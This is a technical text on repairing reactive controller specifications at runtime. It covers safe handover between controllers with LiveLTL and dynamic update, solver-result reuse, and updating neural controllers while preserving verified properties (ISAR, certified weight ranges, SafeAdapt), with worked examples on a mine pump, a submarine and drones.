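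The goal at depth 68 fails only because the specification treats the fast rate as permanent. If each refill instead restored the normal rate until the oxygen fell to 48 units, the submarine could dive to depth 64 at the normal rate, take one more step at the fast rate and arrive at depth 68 with 46 units. It needs 34 to surface from there. Whether this goal survived therefore depended on an assumption about refills that the violating run did not test.

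### A liveness proof: clearing high water

A liveness proof usually uses a ranking function, a quantity that must keep falling until the system reaches its goal. To prove that high water always eventually clears, the rank can be the number of consecutive pumping steps still needed. It starts at 2, and by assumption 1 the water is below the mark one step after the rank reaches 0.

Under the original assumptions, high water excludes methane, so nothing interrupts the pumping and the rank falls from 2 to 1 to 0.

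Without assumption 2, methane can appear while the water is high. The pump must then stop, and the rank goes back to 2. The proof therefore needs the assumption that methane-free windows of two steps keep recurring. If the water is still high when such a window comes, the pump runs for the next two steps and the rank reaches 0.

Georgescu and colleagues consider the window necessary even under the original assumptions, but this seems to be a slip. As long as assumption 2 holds, methane that never clears also keeps the water below the mark, so the goal still holds.

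Now suppose someone deletes the window assumption as well, perhaps after a long stretch of methane has set off a time-limit alarm. The environment can then bring in methane at every other step:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | high | high | high | high | high | high |
| Methane | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Pump | off | off | on | off | on | off |
| Rank | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

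The pump never runs for two steps in a row, so assumption 1 never forces the water down. The controller satisfies both pump rules, the environment satisfies every remaining assumption, and the water stays high forever. Replacing the window with the weaker assumption that methane always eventually clears would not rule out this run, because its methane clears every other step.

The water level in the simulated mine would still fall below the mark of 10 under this pattern. It falls by at least 4 units in a pumping step and rises by at most 2 in an idle one, so from a full mine it goes from 18 to 14, 16, 12, 14, 10, 12 and then 8. The old proof does not show this because assumption 1 covers only two consecutive pumping steps. An engineer could write a new proof that bases the rank on the water level itself, if there were reason to assume that methane never lasts two steps in a row.

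There is also a problem with adding the window assumption during the repair instead of before deployment. The original assumptions permit a run in which methane stays forever and the water stays low, but the window assumption excludes it. The repaired assumptions are then no longer weaker than the old ones, and clause (iii) fails. A slightly different formula avoids this:

```
GF( ¬highwater ∨ (¬methane ∧ X ¬methane) )
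```

Assumption 2 implies this formula. Either the water is low infinitely often, or it stays high from some step on, in which case assumption 2 rules out methane from then on. The formula is also enough for the proof, because if the water stayed high forever, there would be a methane-free window in which the pump would clear it.

### Rechecking the old controller or synthesizing a new one

Checking a fixed controller is easier than finding one, because only the environment's behavior can still vary. The checker searches for a run in which the environment satisfies the new assumptions but the controller violates a new guarantee. If no such run exists, the old controller can stay in service without a handover, and its other behavior, such as not pumping when the water is low, does not change.

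The check can also build on the original proof. In the mine, that proof covered six states, and dropping assumption 2 adds two more, both with methane and high water present. For the two pump rules, the checker only has to examine the new states. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) describes similar methods for software, which store the state graph from a program's previous version and re-explore only the parts a code change affects.

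The old controller can pass or fail by luck. The short pump controller tests for methane first, so it switches the pump off in both new states and passes. A controller that tests for high water first is just as correct under the original specification, which rules out high water and methane occurring together, but it runs the pump in methane and fails. The controller that Georgescu and colleagues synthesized from the original specification evidently worked this way, since in their evaluation it always pumped after high water and failed every episode.

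The original shield also fails the check. Its rule restricts actions only inside the old winning region, so it permits every action in the two new states, including running the pump when methane is present.

A failed check shows only that this controller is unsuitable. The repaired specification may still be realizable, and synthesis is needed to determine whether it is. For safety properties, if the guarantees have not changed, the backward search can start from the old winning region instead of from all states, because weaker assumptions give the environment more moves and so can only shrink the region. For the submarine, the search would start with 1,219 underwater states and remove 276. This shortcut fails when the repair also weakens guarantees, because the winning region can then grow, as it does in the mine, from six states to eight.

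### Reusing solver results

Reuse matters more when the proof involves a neural network, because each query can take minutes. In a query, the verifier checks whether any input in a given region leads to an output in a given set of bad outputs, typically by splitting the problem into cases according to which neurons are active. Some combinations are impossible for every input in the region, such as one neuron being active while another is inactive.

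Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, store these impossible combinations, called conflicts, and use them to skip cases in later queries. They tested the method on two kinds of verification task, among others:

| Task | Average time without reuse | With reuse | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding how far an image can change before a digit classifier may change its answer | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 26% |
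| Verifying certificates for a spacecraft docking controller | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 47% |

Elsaleh and colleagues prove that reuse is sound if the later query concerns the same network and its input region and set of bad outputs lie within those of the earlier query. This is because a combination that is impossible throughout a region is also impossible in any part of it. The condition excludes a network with changed weights. It also excludes the typical runtime repair, which weakens an assumption. This usually enlarges the input region, and a combination that was impossible before may occur in the added part.

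If the network and the bad outputs have not changed, the old proof still covers the old region, and only the added part needs a new query. For example, if engineers had verified a network for oxygen readings from 20 to 64 and the new assumption allowed readings down to 10, the verifier would only have to examine readings from 10 to 20.

Engineers can also make conflicts reusable by running a query on a very wide input region before deployment. Even if the query times out or finds a bad output, the conflicts it collects remain valid for every narrower region. If a later repair stays within the wide region, its verification can start with those conflicts. Much of the saving in the spacecraft tests came from this kind of reuse. The verifier split a region only after a first attempt had timed out, and then passed the conflicts on to the parts.

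*Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) aims at reuse across a wider range of changes, including changes to the input data and the network. Its method starts the mixed-integer solver SYMPHONY from information gathered on an earlier query. Nobody has compared SYMPHONY with the best solvers for network verification, so it is too early to say how much time this method would save after a repair in practice.

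## Switching to the new controller while the system runs

If the old controller fails the check against the repaired specification, a new one has to take over mid-run. Synthesis ensures that the new controller works from the specification's initial states, such as a submarine being at the surface. But it takes over in whatever state the old controller or a fallback has left the system. If that state is outside the new winning region, no controller can guarantee the repaired specification from there, even though the specification is realizable.

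### A corollary about the current state

Georgescu and colleagues (2025) state that their repairs always avoid this problem, because the new winning region contains the state that the violating run has reached. They derive this corollary from two clauses of their soundness theorem: the violating run satisfies the new assumptions, and every run that meets the old guarantees meets the new ones.

The two clauses don't establish this. They show at most that the run so far has not broken the repaired specification, whereas the winning region depends on what can still happen. For example, a car approaching a cliff too fast to brake in time has not yet broken the rule against going over the edge, but it is already outside the winning region.

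The appendix sketches a proof by contradiction. If the repaired shield allowed a run that violates the repaired specification, then either the shield departed from its own strategy or the synthesis tool wrongly reported that the specification was realizable, and the sketch rules out both. This argument covers runs that the new shield has controlled from an initial state, but not a handover partway through a run that began under the old shield. The paper also proves by induction that a shield keeps a run inside its winning region, but the first step requires the starting state to be in that region. At a handover, the starting state is the system's current state, which still has to be shown to be in the new shield's winning region.

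The overcomplicated mine pump repair from the 2026 paper by Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel satisfies all four clauses of the theorem, but its observed run ends in a state from which the environment can force a violation. The simpler repair from 2025 works from every state of the mine.

### The submarine with a lower threshold

The Seaquest experiment could not have exposed the gap, because the submarine had enough oxygen to surface from any depth when the fast rate began. It had 48 units left, which last 24 steps at that rate, and surfacing from the maximum depth of 92 takes 23. In the violation recorded in the repair log, the submarine was at depth 35, from which surfacing takes nine steps and uses 18 units. The diagnostics are consistent with this, since the submarine spent 100% of its evaluation time inside the winning region with the adaptive shield, compared with 71% with the unrepaired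 shield.

Georgescu and colleagues did not test a lower threshold, but the outcome is easy to calculate from their model. Suppose the fast rate begins at 40 units of oxygen, which then last 20 steps. The submarine can surface from depth 80 at most. The old shield allows it to be at depth 92 with 40 units left, because surfacing at the normal rate would use only 23. Under the old goals the submarine goes to that depth, because divers appear there. If the fast rate begins there, the submarine runs out of oxygen at depth 12, three steps from the surface.

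The repaired specification is still realizable here, because a submarine that starts at the surface can avoid going too deep. The observed run satisfies the new assumptions, and the guarantees are no stronger than before. All four clauses of the theorem therefore hold, but the corollary is false.

The shield permits every action in states outside its winning region, so an agent in a lost state would always have a permitted action but no protection.

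### The missing test

An extra test before the switch checks whether the current state is in the new winning region. Synthesis has already computed the region, so the test only has to evaluate one formula on one state. If the state is in the region, the base case of the induction holds, and the new shield's proof applies from the handover on.

The repair loop can include the same test by using the current state as the specification's initial condition. The synthesis tool then accepts only repairs that work from that state, and the loop keeps weakening guarantees until it finds such a repair.

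The test must use the state at the moment of the switch, which may differ from the state when the alarm was raised. A submarine at depth 64 with 48 units of oxygen has 16 more than it needs to surface at the fast rate, so it can stay at that depth for eight steps while the software computes a repair. A ninth step would put it outside the winning region.

The state must also include everything the new guarantees depend on. Readings from a single step show whether the water in the mine is high, but a data bus's values at that step don't show whether a device requested access ten steps ago and is still waiting.

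### Duties that outlast the old controller

Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger study this second problem in *Live Synthesis* (2021). Their basic example is an arbiter that must eventually answer every request with a grant. If an update replaces the arbiter after a request but before the grant, the new arbiter has never seen the request, so it can satisfy its own specification and still leave the client waiting forever.

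Their longer example is a satellite orbiting Mars. Base stations on the ground send it measurements, and after each one the station waits to be told whether to analyse the sample further or take a new one. The satellite also sends reports to Earth, which need data from every station. When one station breaks down, the reports stop, so engineers want a specification without that station. But a working station may be waiting for an instruction during the update, and the new controller has to send it.

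Finkbeiner and colleagues define the correct handover in LiveLTL, an extension of linear temporal logic. A LiveLTL specification consists of the old formula, the new formula and the point in the run where one system replaces the other. The old formula creates no new duties after that point, but the new system must fulfil those that already exist. Technically, every "always" in the old formula stops at the handover, while each "next" and "eventually" that it has already triggered continues. Applied to rules from the bus and the mine, the definition gives these results:

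| Rule in the old specification | What the new controller inherits |
|---|---|
| Every request eventually gets a grant. | a grant for each request still open |
| The two devices never have access at once. | nothing |
| The water is always eventually low. | one more low reading, if the water was high at the last old step |
| The pump is off one step after methane. | pump off at the first new step, if there was methane at the last old step |

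Engineers who want the second rule to remain in force must include it in the new specification. All the inherited obligations can be met in finite time, after which nothing from the old specification applies.

Finkbeiner and colleagues build a monitor alongside the original controller to keep track of the duties. At each step, it updates the part of the formula that is still unfulfilled. In one run with two stations, both have just sent measurements, so the satellite must still send two instructions and a report. If only the first station had sent a measurement, the satellite would have to send only one instruction.

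### Updating after a known run or at any time

If the engineers know the run so far, they can synthesize a controller for exactly the duties that run has left unfulfilled. If they don't, they can ask for a universal update, in which the new controller must be correct whenever it takes over. It has to satisfy every combination of duties the old system could have left unfulfilled, so fewer controllers qualify.

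Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that both kinds of synthesis can take time doubly exponential in the length of the old and new specifications, the same bound as for ordinary synthesis from linear temporal logic. Checking a finished controller is easier. It is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only a polynomial amount of memory.

The tests covered 21 updates: nine between robot missions and twelve between specifications such as arbiters and communication protocols. A universal update existed for 17 of them, including all nine between robot missions. Where a solution existed, the inherited duties added little computing time. For example, adding a second station to the satellite's specification took 16.3 seconds without these duties and 17.2 seconds with them.

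The four failures were two arbiter updates and two updates to the receiver of a communication protocol. In the arbiter updates, the new specification forbids a grant that nobody has requested. A grant for an old request counts as unrequested under the new specification, so the action needed to fulfill the old duty is forbidden. A switch was still possible in 6 of the 11 possible combinations of open duties for one arbiter, and in 2 of 4 for the other. Engineers could therefore let the old arbiter answer the open requests and then switch.

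### Inherited duties after a broken assumption

Finkbeiner and colleagues assume that the old system was correct up to the update, as in planned maintenance. A repair begins after an assumption has failed, so LiveLTL gives strange results unless engineers choose the old formula carefully.

If the old formula is the full specification, which requires the guarantees to hold only if the assumptions do, then violating an assumption makes the formula true, and nothing carries over for the new system to satisfy. On the data bus, once somebody locked the bus, the new system would not have to grant it to any of the devices already waiting.

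If the old formula contains only the guarantees, the new system may inherit requirements that it cannot meet. In the mine, for example, a new controller that takes over just after methane and high water have coincided inherits two conflicting requirements for the pump, and no controller can satisfy both.

A better choice is to apply the *repaired* guarantees to the whole run, including the part before the handover. In the mine, the only remaining obligation under the repaired rules is to keep the pump off. On the bus, the repair that assumes the lock always eventually ends keeps all four guarantees, so the waiting devices' requests still stand and the new arbiter can serve them. If a repair deletes a guarantee, any unmet obligations under it end too, and somebody should tell whoever is waiting.

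A GR(1) specification can represent this kind of duty with an extra variable that is true while a request is open. The recurring goal is that the variable always eventually becomes false. Georgescu and colleagues already use such a variable for high water. If the new controller starts with the variable's current value, the test for the winning region also covers the open duties, and synthesis stays polynomial in the number of states.

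De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, combine the two tests in a similar way for tasks that end after finitely many steps. In their setting, an agent is already pursuing one goal when it receives another. The old goal counts from the start of the run and the new goal from the present. Their method works as follows:

1. An automaton, a machine with finitely many states, follows the old goal during the run. Its current state records what the agent still has to do.
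2. When a new goal arrives, the program builds an automaton for it and combines the two into a game.
3. The program solves the game and tests whether the present state is in the winning region. If it is, the agent switches to the new strategy.

Here the old goal, including any "always" rules in it, stays in force until it is achieved. LiveLTL would end those rules at the handover. The worst-case time is again doubly exponential in the length of the goals, but only polynomial in the length of the run so far.

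The program saves time by keeping the automata for earlier goals in memory. In tests on a laptop, with a one-hour limit per problem, it added 892 of 1,230 goals. A version that rewrote the old goals as formulas and built new automata from them each time added 692. On the simplest navigation problem, adding a goal took 5.5 seconds on average with stored automata and 118 seconds without them.

*Live Synthesis* also inspired an earlier method for finite tasks in *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023), which handles new duties and new rights that arrive during execution. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) instead covers actuator failures, which remove some of the system's moves. It uses strategy templates to adapt an existing winning strategy to the moves that remain.

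### Synthesizing the moment of the switch

The methods so far take the moment of the handover as given. In dynamic controller update, engineers specify what must hold during the transition, and synthesis determines when to switch. Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues tried this approach on seven case studies in *Assured and correct dynamic update of controllers* (2016). The journal article *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* (2020) also covers changes to the system's software components. Both versions of the method guarantee that the transition is safe and eventually happens.

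Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel (2021), in *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs*, extend the method to drone missions with recurring goals. They split the handover into four events:

- The new controller replaces the old one in the drone's computer. This can happen at any moment.
- The old rules stop applying.
- The new rules start applying.
- The drone loads or removes software modules, such as an image filter.

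The new controller decides when the last three events happen. It must obey the old safety rules until it signals their end, and the whole new specification from the moment it signals its start. It must also eventually complete all three events. The engineers add a transition requirement, which by default is that the new rules must start before the old ones stop.

Synthesis also produces a function that maps each state of the old controller to a starting state of the new one. The function is needed because the system keeps running during synthesis, so its state can change before the new controller is ready. In one example, a drone is carrying two packages to location C when its delivery instructions change. If the new controller is ready before the drone reaches C, it takes over with both packages still on board. If it is ready later, the drone has already delivered them, picked up a third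 and set off for A. The same new controller handles both cases, because the function gives it a starting state that matches the packages on board.

Sometimes the controller has to delay the switch. Suppose the new rules also forbid carrying three packages at once, and the drone is about to pick up a third under the old rules. The synthesized controller first drops two packages at C and picks up the third as the old instructions require. It then adopts the new rules.

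Zudaire and colleagues treat open duties in the opposite way to *Live Synthesis*. They drop all old liveness duties when the new controller takes over, because a drone may need to abandon a delivery. Engineers who want to keep a duty must write it into the transition requirement. For repairs, inheriting duties by default seems safer. If an inherited duty cannot be met, the synthesis tool reports that no controller exists, but if engineers forget to carry over a duty, the client waits and no monitor can ever report a definite violation.

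### When the old and new rules conflict

The default transition requirement cannot be met if no state satisfies both sets of safety rules. In an example from Zudaire and colleagues, a drone patrols the left side of a grid and must stay out of a no-fly zone on the right. The new mission swaps the two sides, so wherever the drone is, it breaks either the old no-fly rule or the new one.

Zudaire and colleagues permit a gap between the end of the old rules and the start of the new ones, but they restrict what the drone may do in it. The drone may cross only along the bottom row of the grid, and the new rules apply once it has crossed. If the engineers dropped this transition requirement, the drone could do anything during the gap.

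They flew a version of this mission with a small quadcopter, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, and tested three other changes in flight or in simulation:

| Change of mission | Aircraft | Grid cells | Synthesis of first controller | Synthesis of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patrol areas and no-fly zones | real quadcopter | 163 | 0.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Half the mapping area, because the battery drains too fast | simulated plane | 1,251 | 0.5 s | 1.8 s |
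| From fire lookout to a close survey of one area | simulated quadcopter | 1,834 | 0.3 s | 36.8 s |
| From high patrol to a low search for red objects | real quadcopter | 48 | 0.4 s | 15 s |

Updates took longer to synthesize than the original missions, as the new controller has to work from every state the old one might be in. The largest grids were manageable because those controllers step through the cells one at a time and don't represent each cell separately.

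In the fire mission, the new controller took over while the drone was flying between two cells. It ended the old rules at once but waited until the drone arrived before resetting the list of cells and starting the new mission. It then made the drone turn a full circle before loading the new module, because no rule forbade it. Engineers therefore have to write a rule against anything they don't want to happen during a transition.

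The battery mission comes closest to a repair after a failed assumption. A person chose the smaller area, and the software computed how to switch to it. The method needs two adjustments before it can be used for such a repair. Zudaire and colleagues let the controller choose when the model of its environment changes, which makes sense for a new software module. When an assumption fails, the environment has already changed by the time of the alarm, so synthesis should use the repaired assumptions from the start of the handover. If a fallback runs the system during the repair, synthesis should also treat the fallback as the old controller, because the handover will begin from one of the fallback's states.

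The method also has limits that matter for larger systems. It covers recurring goals but not every liveness property, the tests involved one aircraft at a time, and the software changed all its modules in a single step.

### The order of checks

A program can carry out the checks in an order that avoids unnecessary work:

1. **Read the current state.** The program collects the sensor readings, the system's own settings and any stored information about open duties. If it can't trust a reading, the fallback stays in control.
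2. **Test the state against the new winning region, leaving out the open duties.** If this test fails, the next one will fail too, because extra duties can only make the region smaller. The repair loop should then look for weaker guarantees, starting from the current state. The fallback may also be able to steer the system into the region first.
3. **Add the open duties and test again.** If the state is now outside, the old controller or the fallback can try to finish some duties before the switch, provided its own proof still holds. Otherwise somebody has to decide which duties to drop.
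4. **Check the transition requirement.** If the old and new rules can't overlap, the engineers must allow a gap and say what the system may do in it.
5. **Repeat the tests on the latest state and switch within one control step.** The new controller must start from the current state and the current list of duties, with no chance for either to change in between. The drone software does this by reading the old controller's state, replacing the controller and setting the new one's state as a single indivisible operation.

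For step 3, De Giacomo and colleagues describe two ways to choose which goals to keep. The program can search for a largest set of goals that is still achievable, which may require trying exponentially many combinations. Or the engineers can rank the goals, and the program keeps the most important ones that are achievable together. In a repair, the ranking would put safety rules above open requests.

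The search in step 2 may also find nothing. *Adapting specifications for reactive controllers* (Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2023) reports that its repair procedure, which the 2025 shield relies on, finds a realizable specification in "almost all cases". When it finds none, the fallback has to stay in control.

If no action can guarantee safety from the current state, the system should still take the action with the best chance of keeping it safe. A submarine at depth 92 with 40 units of oxygen can't be sure of surfacing if it keeps consuming oxygen at the fast rate, but it should still climb, because it will reach the surface if consumption returns to normal within 17 steps.

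## Updating the learned component without losing what was verified

The repairs described so far do not change the network's weights. Retraining does not affect a shield's proof, but in some systems engineers have proved a property of the network itself, such as that it steers a vehicle safely from a certain set of starting positions. Retraining changes nearly all the weights, so neither that proof nor the solver results saved from it apply to the new network.

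Even a small amount of training can do harm. A network uses the same weights for everything it does, so training it on new cases often worsens its performance on old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) point out in *SAFEADAPT* that a shield can hide this effect, because it keeps correcting a network that no longer chooses safe actions.

### Repairing failures while keeping what works

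Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, give the example of a care robot that must reach a patient's bed soon after an alarm. It succeeds from everywhere except the kitchen, but retraining it to succeed from there might make it fail from the living room. They define repair with preservation as finding new weights that make the system succeed from as many failing starting states as possible, on condition that every starting state already proved successful stays proved. The old network meets this condition, so a solution always exists, though it may repair nothing.

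Since there are infinitely many starting states, Lu and colleagues divide them into small regions and run a verifier, Verisig, on each. The system succeeds from every state in a region that Verisig accepts, but it may also do so in a region that Verisig rejects. They also simulate 100 random starts per region. A region is classed as proved if Verisig accepts it, failing if at least one simulated start fails, and undecided otherwise.

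Their algorithm, Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR), measures how close each run came to failure. One test case is an underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. Its margin is the smallest distance to either limit during the run, and a negative margin means failure. The search goes as follows:

1. Pick the failing region with the highest average margin, which is probably the easiest to repair.
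2. Add a small random number to every weight and compute the score below.
3. Keep the new weights if the score rises. If it falls, sometimes keep them anyway, but less and less often as the search goes on. This lets the search leave dead ends.
4. Whatever the score, reject the new weights if any simulated start from a protected region now fails.
5. After 100 tries, add the newly repaired regions to the protected ones and turn to the next failing region.
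6. At the end, run the verifier on every region again.

```
score = average margin over the failing starts
        + λ × average of log(margin) over the protected starts
```

The logarithm acts as a barrier against regressions because the penalty grows steeply as a margin nears zero. Halving a margin from 0.02 to 0.01 adds as much penalty as halving it from 1 to 0.5. But the logarithm is averaged over many starts. The vehicle has 141 proved regions and therefore 14,100 protected starts, so even the maximum penalty of 1,000 for a single failed start lowers the average by only 0.07. Step 4, rather than the logarithm, stops the search from sacrificing a few protected starts.

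The second test case is a car in a valley that must reach a hilltop within 110 seconds and has to back up the opposite slope first to gain speed. These are the numbers of regions before and after repair:

| | Vehicle, before | Vehicle, after | Car, before | Car, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 141 | 173 | 366 | 469 |
| Undecided | 963 | 1,661 | 11 | 21 |
| Failing | 896 | 166 | 523 | 410 |

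Every region proved before the repair was still proved afterwards. Lu and colleagues report that ISAR repaired 730 of the vehicle's failing regions (81.4%) and 123 of the car's (23.5%), counting a region as repaired if none of its 100 simulated starts fails any more. The number of proved regions rose by only 32 for the vehicle, so at most 32 of its 730 repaired regions are proved. For the car, the counts imply that at least 102 of the 123 are proved.

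The car's counts also show a loss. If ISAR repaired 123 of 523 failing regions, 400 should remain, but the table lists 410. The other ten must come from the 11 undecided regions, which ISAR does not protect. ISAR therefore preserves only what the verifier could prove, so a region that worked without a proof may stop working.

In *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025) compared ISAR with other ways to repair a network. In the car task, reinforcement learning with one common algorithm repaired about as many failing regions as ISAR (23.9%) but lost the proofs for 89.1% of the regions already proved. Two methods that train the network to imitate a model-based controller lost 89.1% and 91.3%. However, ISAR's safeguards make it slower, and it took 1,560 seconds for the vehicle. Without them, it took 27 seconds and repaired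 just as many regions, but lost nine of the 141 proofs.

Verification takes much longer still. Each region takes an average of 360 seconds, so one pass over the vehicle's 2,000 regions uses 200 processor-hours, and ISAR needs one pass before the search and another after it. Lu and colleagues intend the algorithm for offline use, after someone has found failures in a deployed system.

During a runtime repair, the new network may also take over from a starting state that the results don't cover. The vehicle's regions cover distances from 12 to 22 metres, so if the new network takes over 35 metres from the pipe, none of the 2,000 results applies at that moment. And if the repair follows a change in the vehicle's dynamics, the list of proved regions is out of date, because Verisig proved them for the old dynamics.

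### Certified ranges of weights

With ISAR, every further update needs new verification. Engineers can instead prove in advance that every network whose weights lie within a set range meets the specification. Later training then needs no new proof as long as the weights stay within that range. The train's shield used the same idea for unknown physical quantities.

A single neuron is enough to run the mine pump. Each signal counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the pump runs at the next step if the score is positive:

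```
score = 1.0 × highwater − 2.0 × methane − 0.5
```

Now let each of the three numbers vary by up to 0.2 in either direction. The lowest score combines the lowest value of every number that counts, and the highest score combines the highest values:

| High water | Methane | Score | Range of scores | Repaired rules require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −0.5 | −0.7 to −0.3 | nothing |
| yes | no | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | on |
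| no | yes | −2.5 | −2.9 to −2.1 | off |
| yes | yes | −1.5 | −2.1 to −0.9 | off |

No range crosses zero where the rules impose a requirement, so every network in this box of weights obeys the repaired pump rules. If each number could vary by 0.25, the range in the second row would reach zero and the proof would fail.

Suppose the network is now trained to save money by pumping early, while power is cheap, and the proposed update raises the constant from −0.5 to 0.1. The pump would then also run when neither signal is present. The update rule moves the constant back to the nearest permitted value, −0.3, so the pump stays off in that case. The guarantee survives, but the rejected network was also safe, with scores of 1.1, −1.9 and −0.9 in the other three rows. A lopsided range for the constant, from −0.6 to 0.2, would have included it, and the same arithmetic proves that range safe.

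### Finding a useful range in a larger network

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, turn this idea into a general method. They call an update procedure safe if it satisfies the following condition, where θ stands for the current weights and δ for the highest acceptable loss:

```
for every new dataset D:
    expected loss on the old task, with weights θ + update(θ, D),  ≤  δ
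```

The condition covers every possible dataset, even one chosen by an attacker. It does not require the updated network to perform well on the new task. Leaving the weights unchanged satisfies it if the current network does, so the practical problem is to find a box large enough for the network to learn.

Their program starts with a box around the trained weights and applies interval calculations like the one above to the network, layer by layer. This bounds the worst result that any network in the box could produce on each test example, and takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally. The program then alternates between widening the box and adjusting a penalty up or down according to whether the worst-case bound exceeds δ. After the search, it computes the worst-case accuracy over the finished box, which serves as the certificate.

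During later training, the program moves any weight that leaves the box back to the nearest edge. This works with any training algorithm. If there are several earlier tasks, the program computes a box for each and keeps the weights within their overlap, which can become very small.

The interval calculation is exact for one neuron but loose for deep networks, because it ignores how neurons' outputs depend on each other. Suppose a hidden neuron's output lies between 0.45 and 1.15, and two neurons in the next layer copy it. Their difference is always 0, but the calculated interval runs from −0.7 to 0.7. The looseness also multiplies from layer to layer. If a neuron has 64 inputs with weights of size 0.1, an interval of width 0.01 on each input becomes an interval of width 0.064 on the output. After three such layers the width is 2.6, as long as the neurons stay active.

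The range of a first-layer weight passes through all of this, so it must be tiny to keep the final interval within the specification. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network can end up with almost no room to change, while the last layers keep some. The loose bounds make the program reject some safe boxes, but they never make a certificate wrong.

The experiments certified all the layers of a small network that reads handwritten digits. For an 18-layer image classifier, and for hate-speech and sentiment classifiers built on language models, they trained and certified only a small part at the end and left the large pretrained network fixed. If the fault lies in the fixed part, the certified range offers no way to correct it.

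The largest box is not always the best one, either. The search tends to widen the ranges of weights that hardly affect the output and to freeze the weights the next task needs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save boxes along the way and later choose one that suits the new data. A few samples from the next task help even more. In a difficult version of the digit test, accuracy on the second task was 20% with an ordinary box, 39% at best without samples, and 73% when the program used samples to freeze the 82.5% of weights that mattered least to that task. After an alarm, engineers may well have samples of the new conditions, so computing the box then could be better than using one from before deployment. For the digit network, this computation took about 13 seconds.

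The certificate for a classifier is statistical because nobody can test the classifier on every possible image. At 99% confidence, the standard correction (Hoeffding's inequality) subtracts 4.8 percentage points from the measured worst-case accuracy with 1,000 independent test images, and 1.5 points with 10,000. The test images must be separate from those the program used to shape the box.

Even a correct guarantee of overall accuracy may be the wrong kind for a safety-critical system. A methane detector with a certified accuracy of 95% could make all its errors on images that do show methane. Engineers would have to certify a separate limit on how often the detector misses methane, using test images that resemble those in the mine.

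### SafeAdapt: the same idea for an agent's actions

Anisimov and colleagues apply certified ranges to reinforcement learning and replace average accuracy with a condition on every state. In each state, engineers first label an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to a forbidden state, and safe otherwise. The network gives each action a probability, and the deployed agent always takes the most probable one. The specification requires this action to be safe in every state that has at least one unsafe action.

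The most probable action is hard to optimize because it switches abruptly from one action to another, so the method uses the total probability of the safe actions instead. If a state has M safe actions and their total probability exceeds M/(M + 1), the most probable action must be safe. For example, with two safe actions the threshold is 2/3. Above that threshold, at least one safe action has a probability above 1/3, and all the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3.

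Below the threshold, an agent can switch to an unsafe action even though the total probability of its safe actions has risen. An agent that takes its most probable action acts safely when two safe actions have probabilities of 45% and 15% and an unsafe one has 40%. If those probabilities change to 38%, 23% and 39%, the safe total rises from 60% to 61%, but the agent takes the unsafe action.

The program looks for a large box in which the total stays above the threshold in every relevant state, using the highest threshold that any state needs. Training on a new task then proceeds as usual, with the weights clipped to the box after each step. The theorem promises:

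```
for every set of weights in the box, and every state with an unsafe action:
    the most probable action is safe
```

It holds at every moment of training and for any starting state, under these conditions:

- The states and actions are finite in number, so that the program can check them all.
- Every state has at least one safe action.
- The original network already exceeds the threshold.
- The agent always takes its most probable action and never picks one at random.

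The last condition excludes the random actions that agents normally use to explore. An agent that explores in the real system can still do something unsafe, even though its most probable action is always safe.

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses ice with holes in it. In Poisoned Apple, it collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. The new task has the holes or apples in different places. The comparison includes unrestricted training and elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered for the old task. The averages cover ten runs:

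| World and method | Old task: states with a safe choice | Old task: safe episodes | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, penalty | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, penalty | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
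| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Poisoned Apple, the two other methods had no unsafe episodes, but their agents would have chosen an unsafe action in 7% of the relevant states. The agents never reached those states from the usual start. SafeAdapt's guarantee would also hold from a different start.

The guarantee does not cover performance. The Poisoned Apple agent scored 1.96 on the old task before the update, and SafeAdapt kept it safe but lost more than half of that reward. On a larger 8 × 8 lake, the SafeAdapt agent solved the new task in 88% of runs. Unrestricted training produced an agent that always solved the new task but left only 49% of the old task's relevant states with a safe choice.

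### A changed specification needs a new range

SafeAdapt's guarantee covers only the holes in the old lake, so the agent may still fall into any of the new lake's holes while learning to cross it. This makes sense for an agent that will return to the old task, but a runtime repair usually begins because the old description of the environment is no longer true.

For the pump neuron, the original specification assumes that methane and high water never coincide, so a proof needs to cover only the other three input combinations. The proof could certify every network with a high-water weight between 0.9 and 2.1, a methane weight between −3.0 and −0.9, and a constant between −0.6 and −0.4, since all of them satisfy that specification. But the network with values 2.0, −1.0 and −0.5 scores 0.5 when both signals are present, so it pumps in methane. Training could reach that network without leaving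 the certified range.

Engineers therefore have to check the range again after the specification changes. Sometimes the check is short. For example, the earlier range of ±0.2 also passes the row with both signals, so it remains valid under the repaired rules. If the current network violates the new specification, no range around it can pass. The engineers must first repair the network with a method such as ISAR, and can then compute a range around the result.

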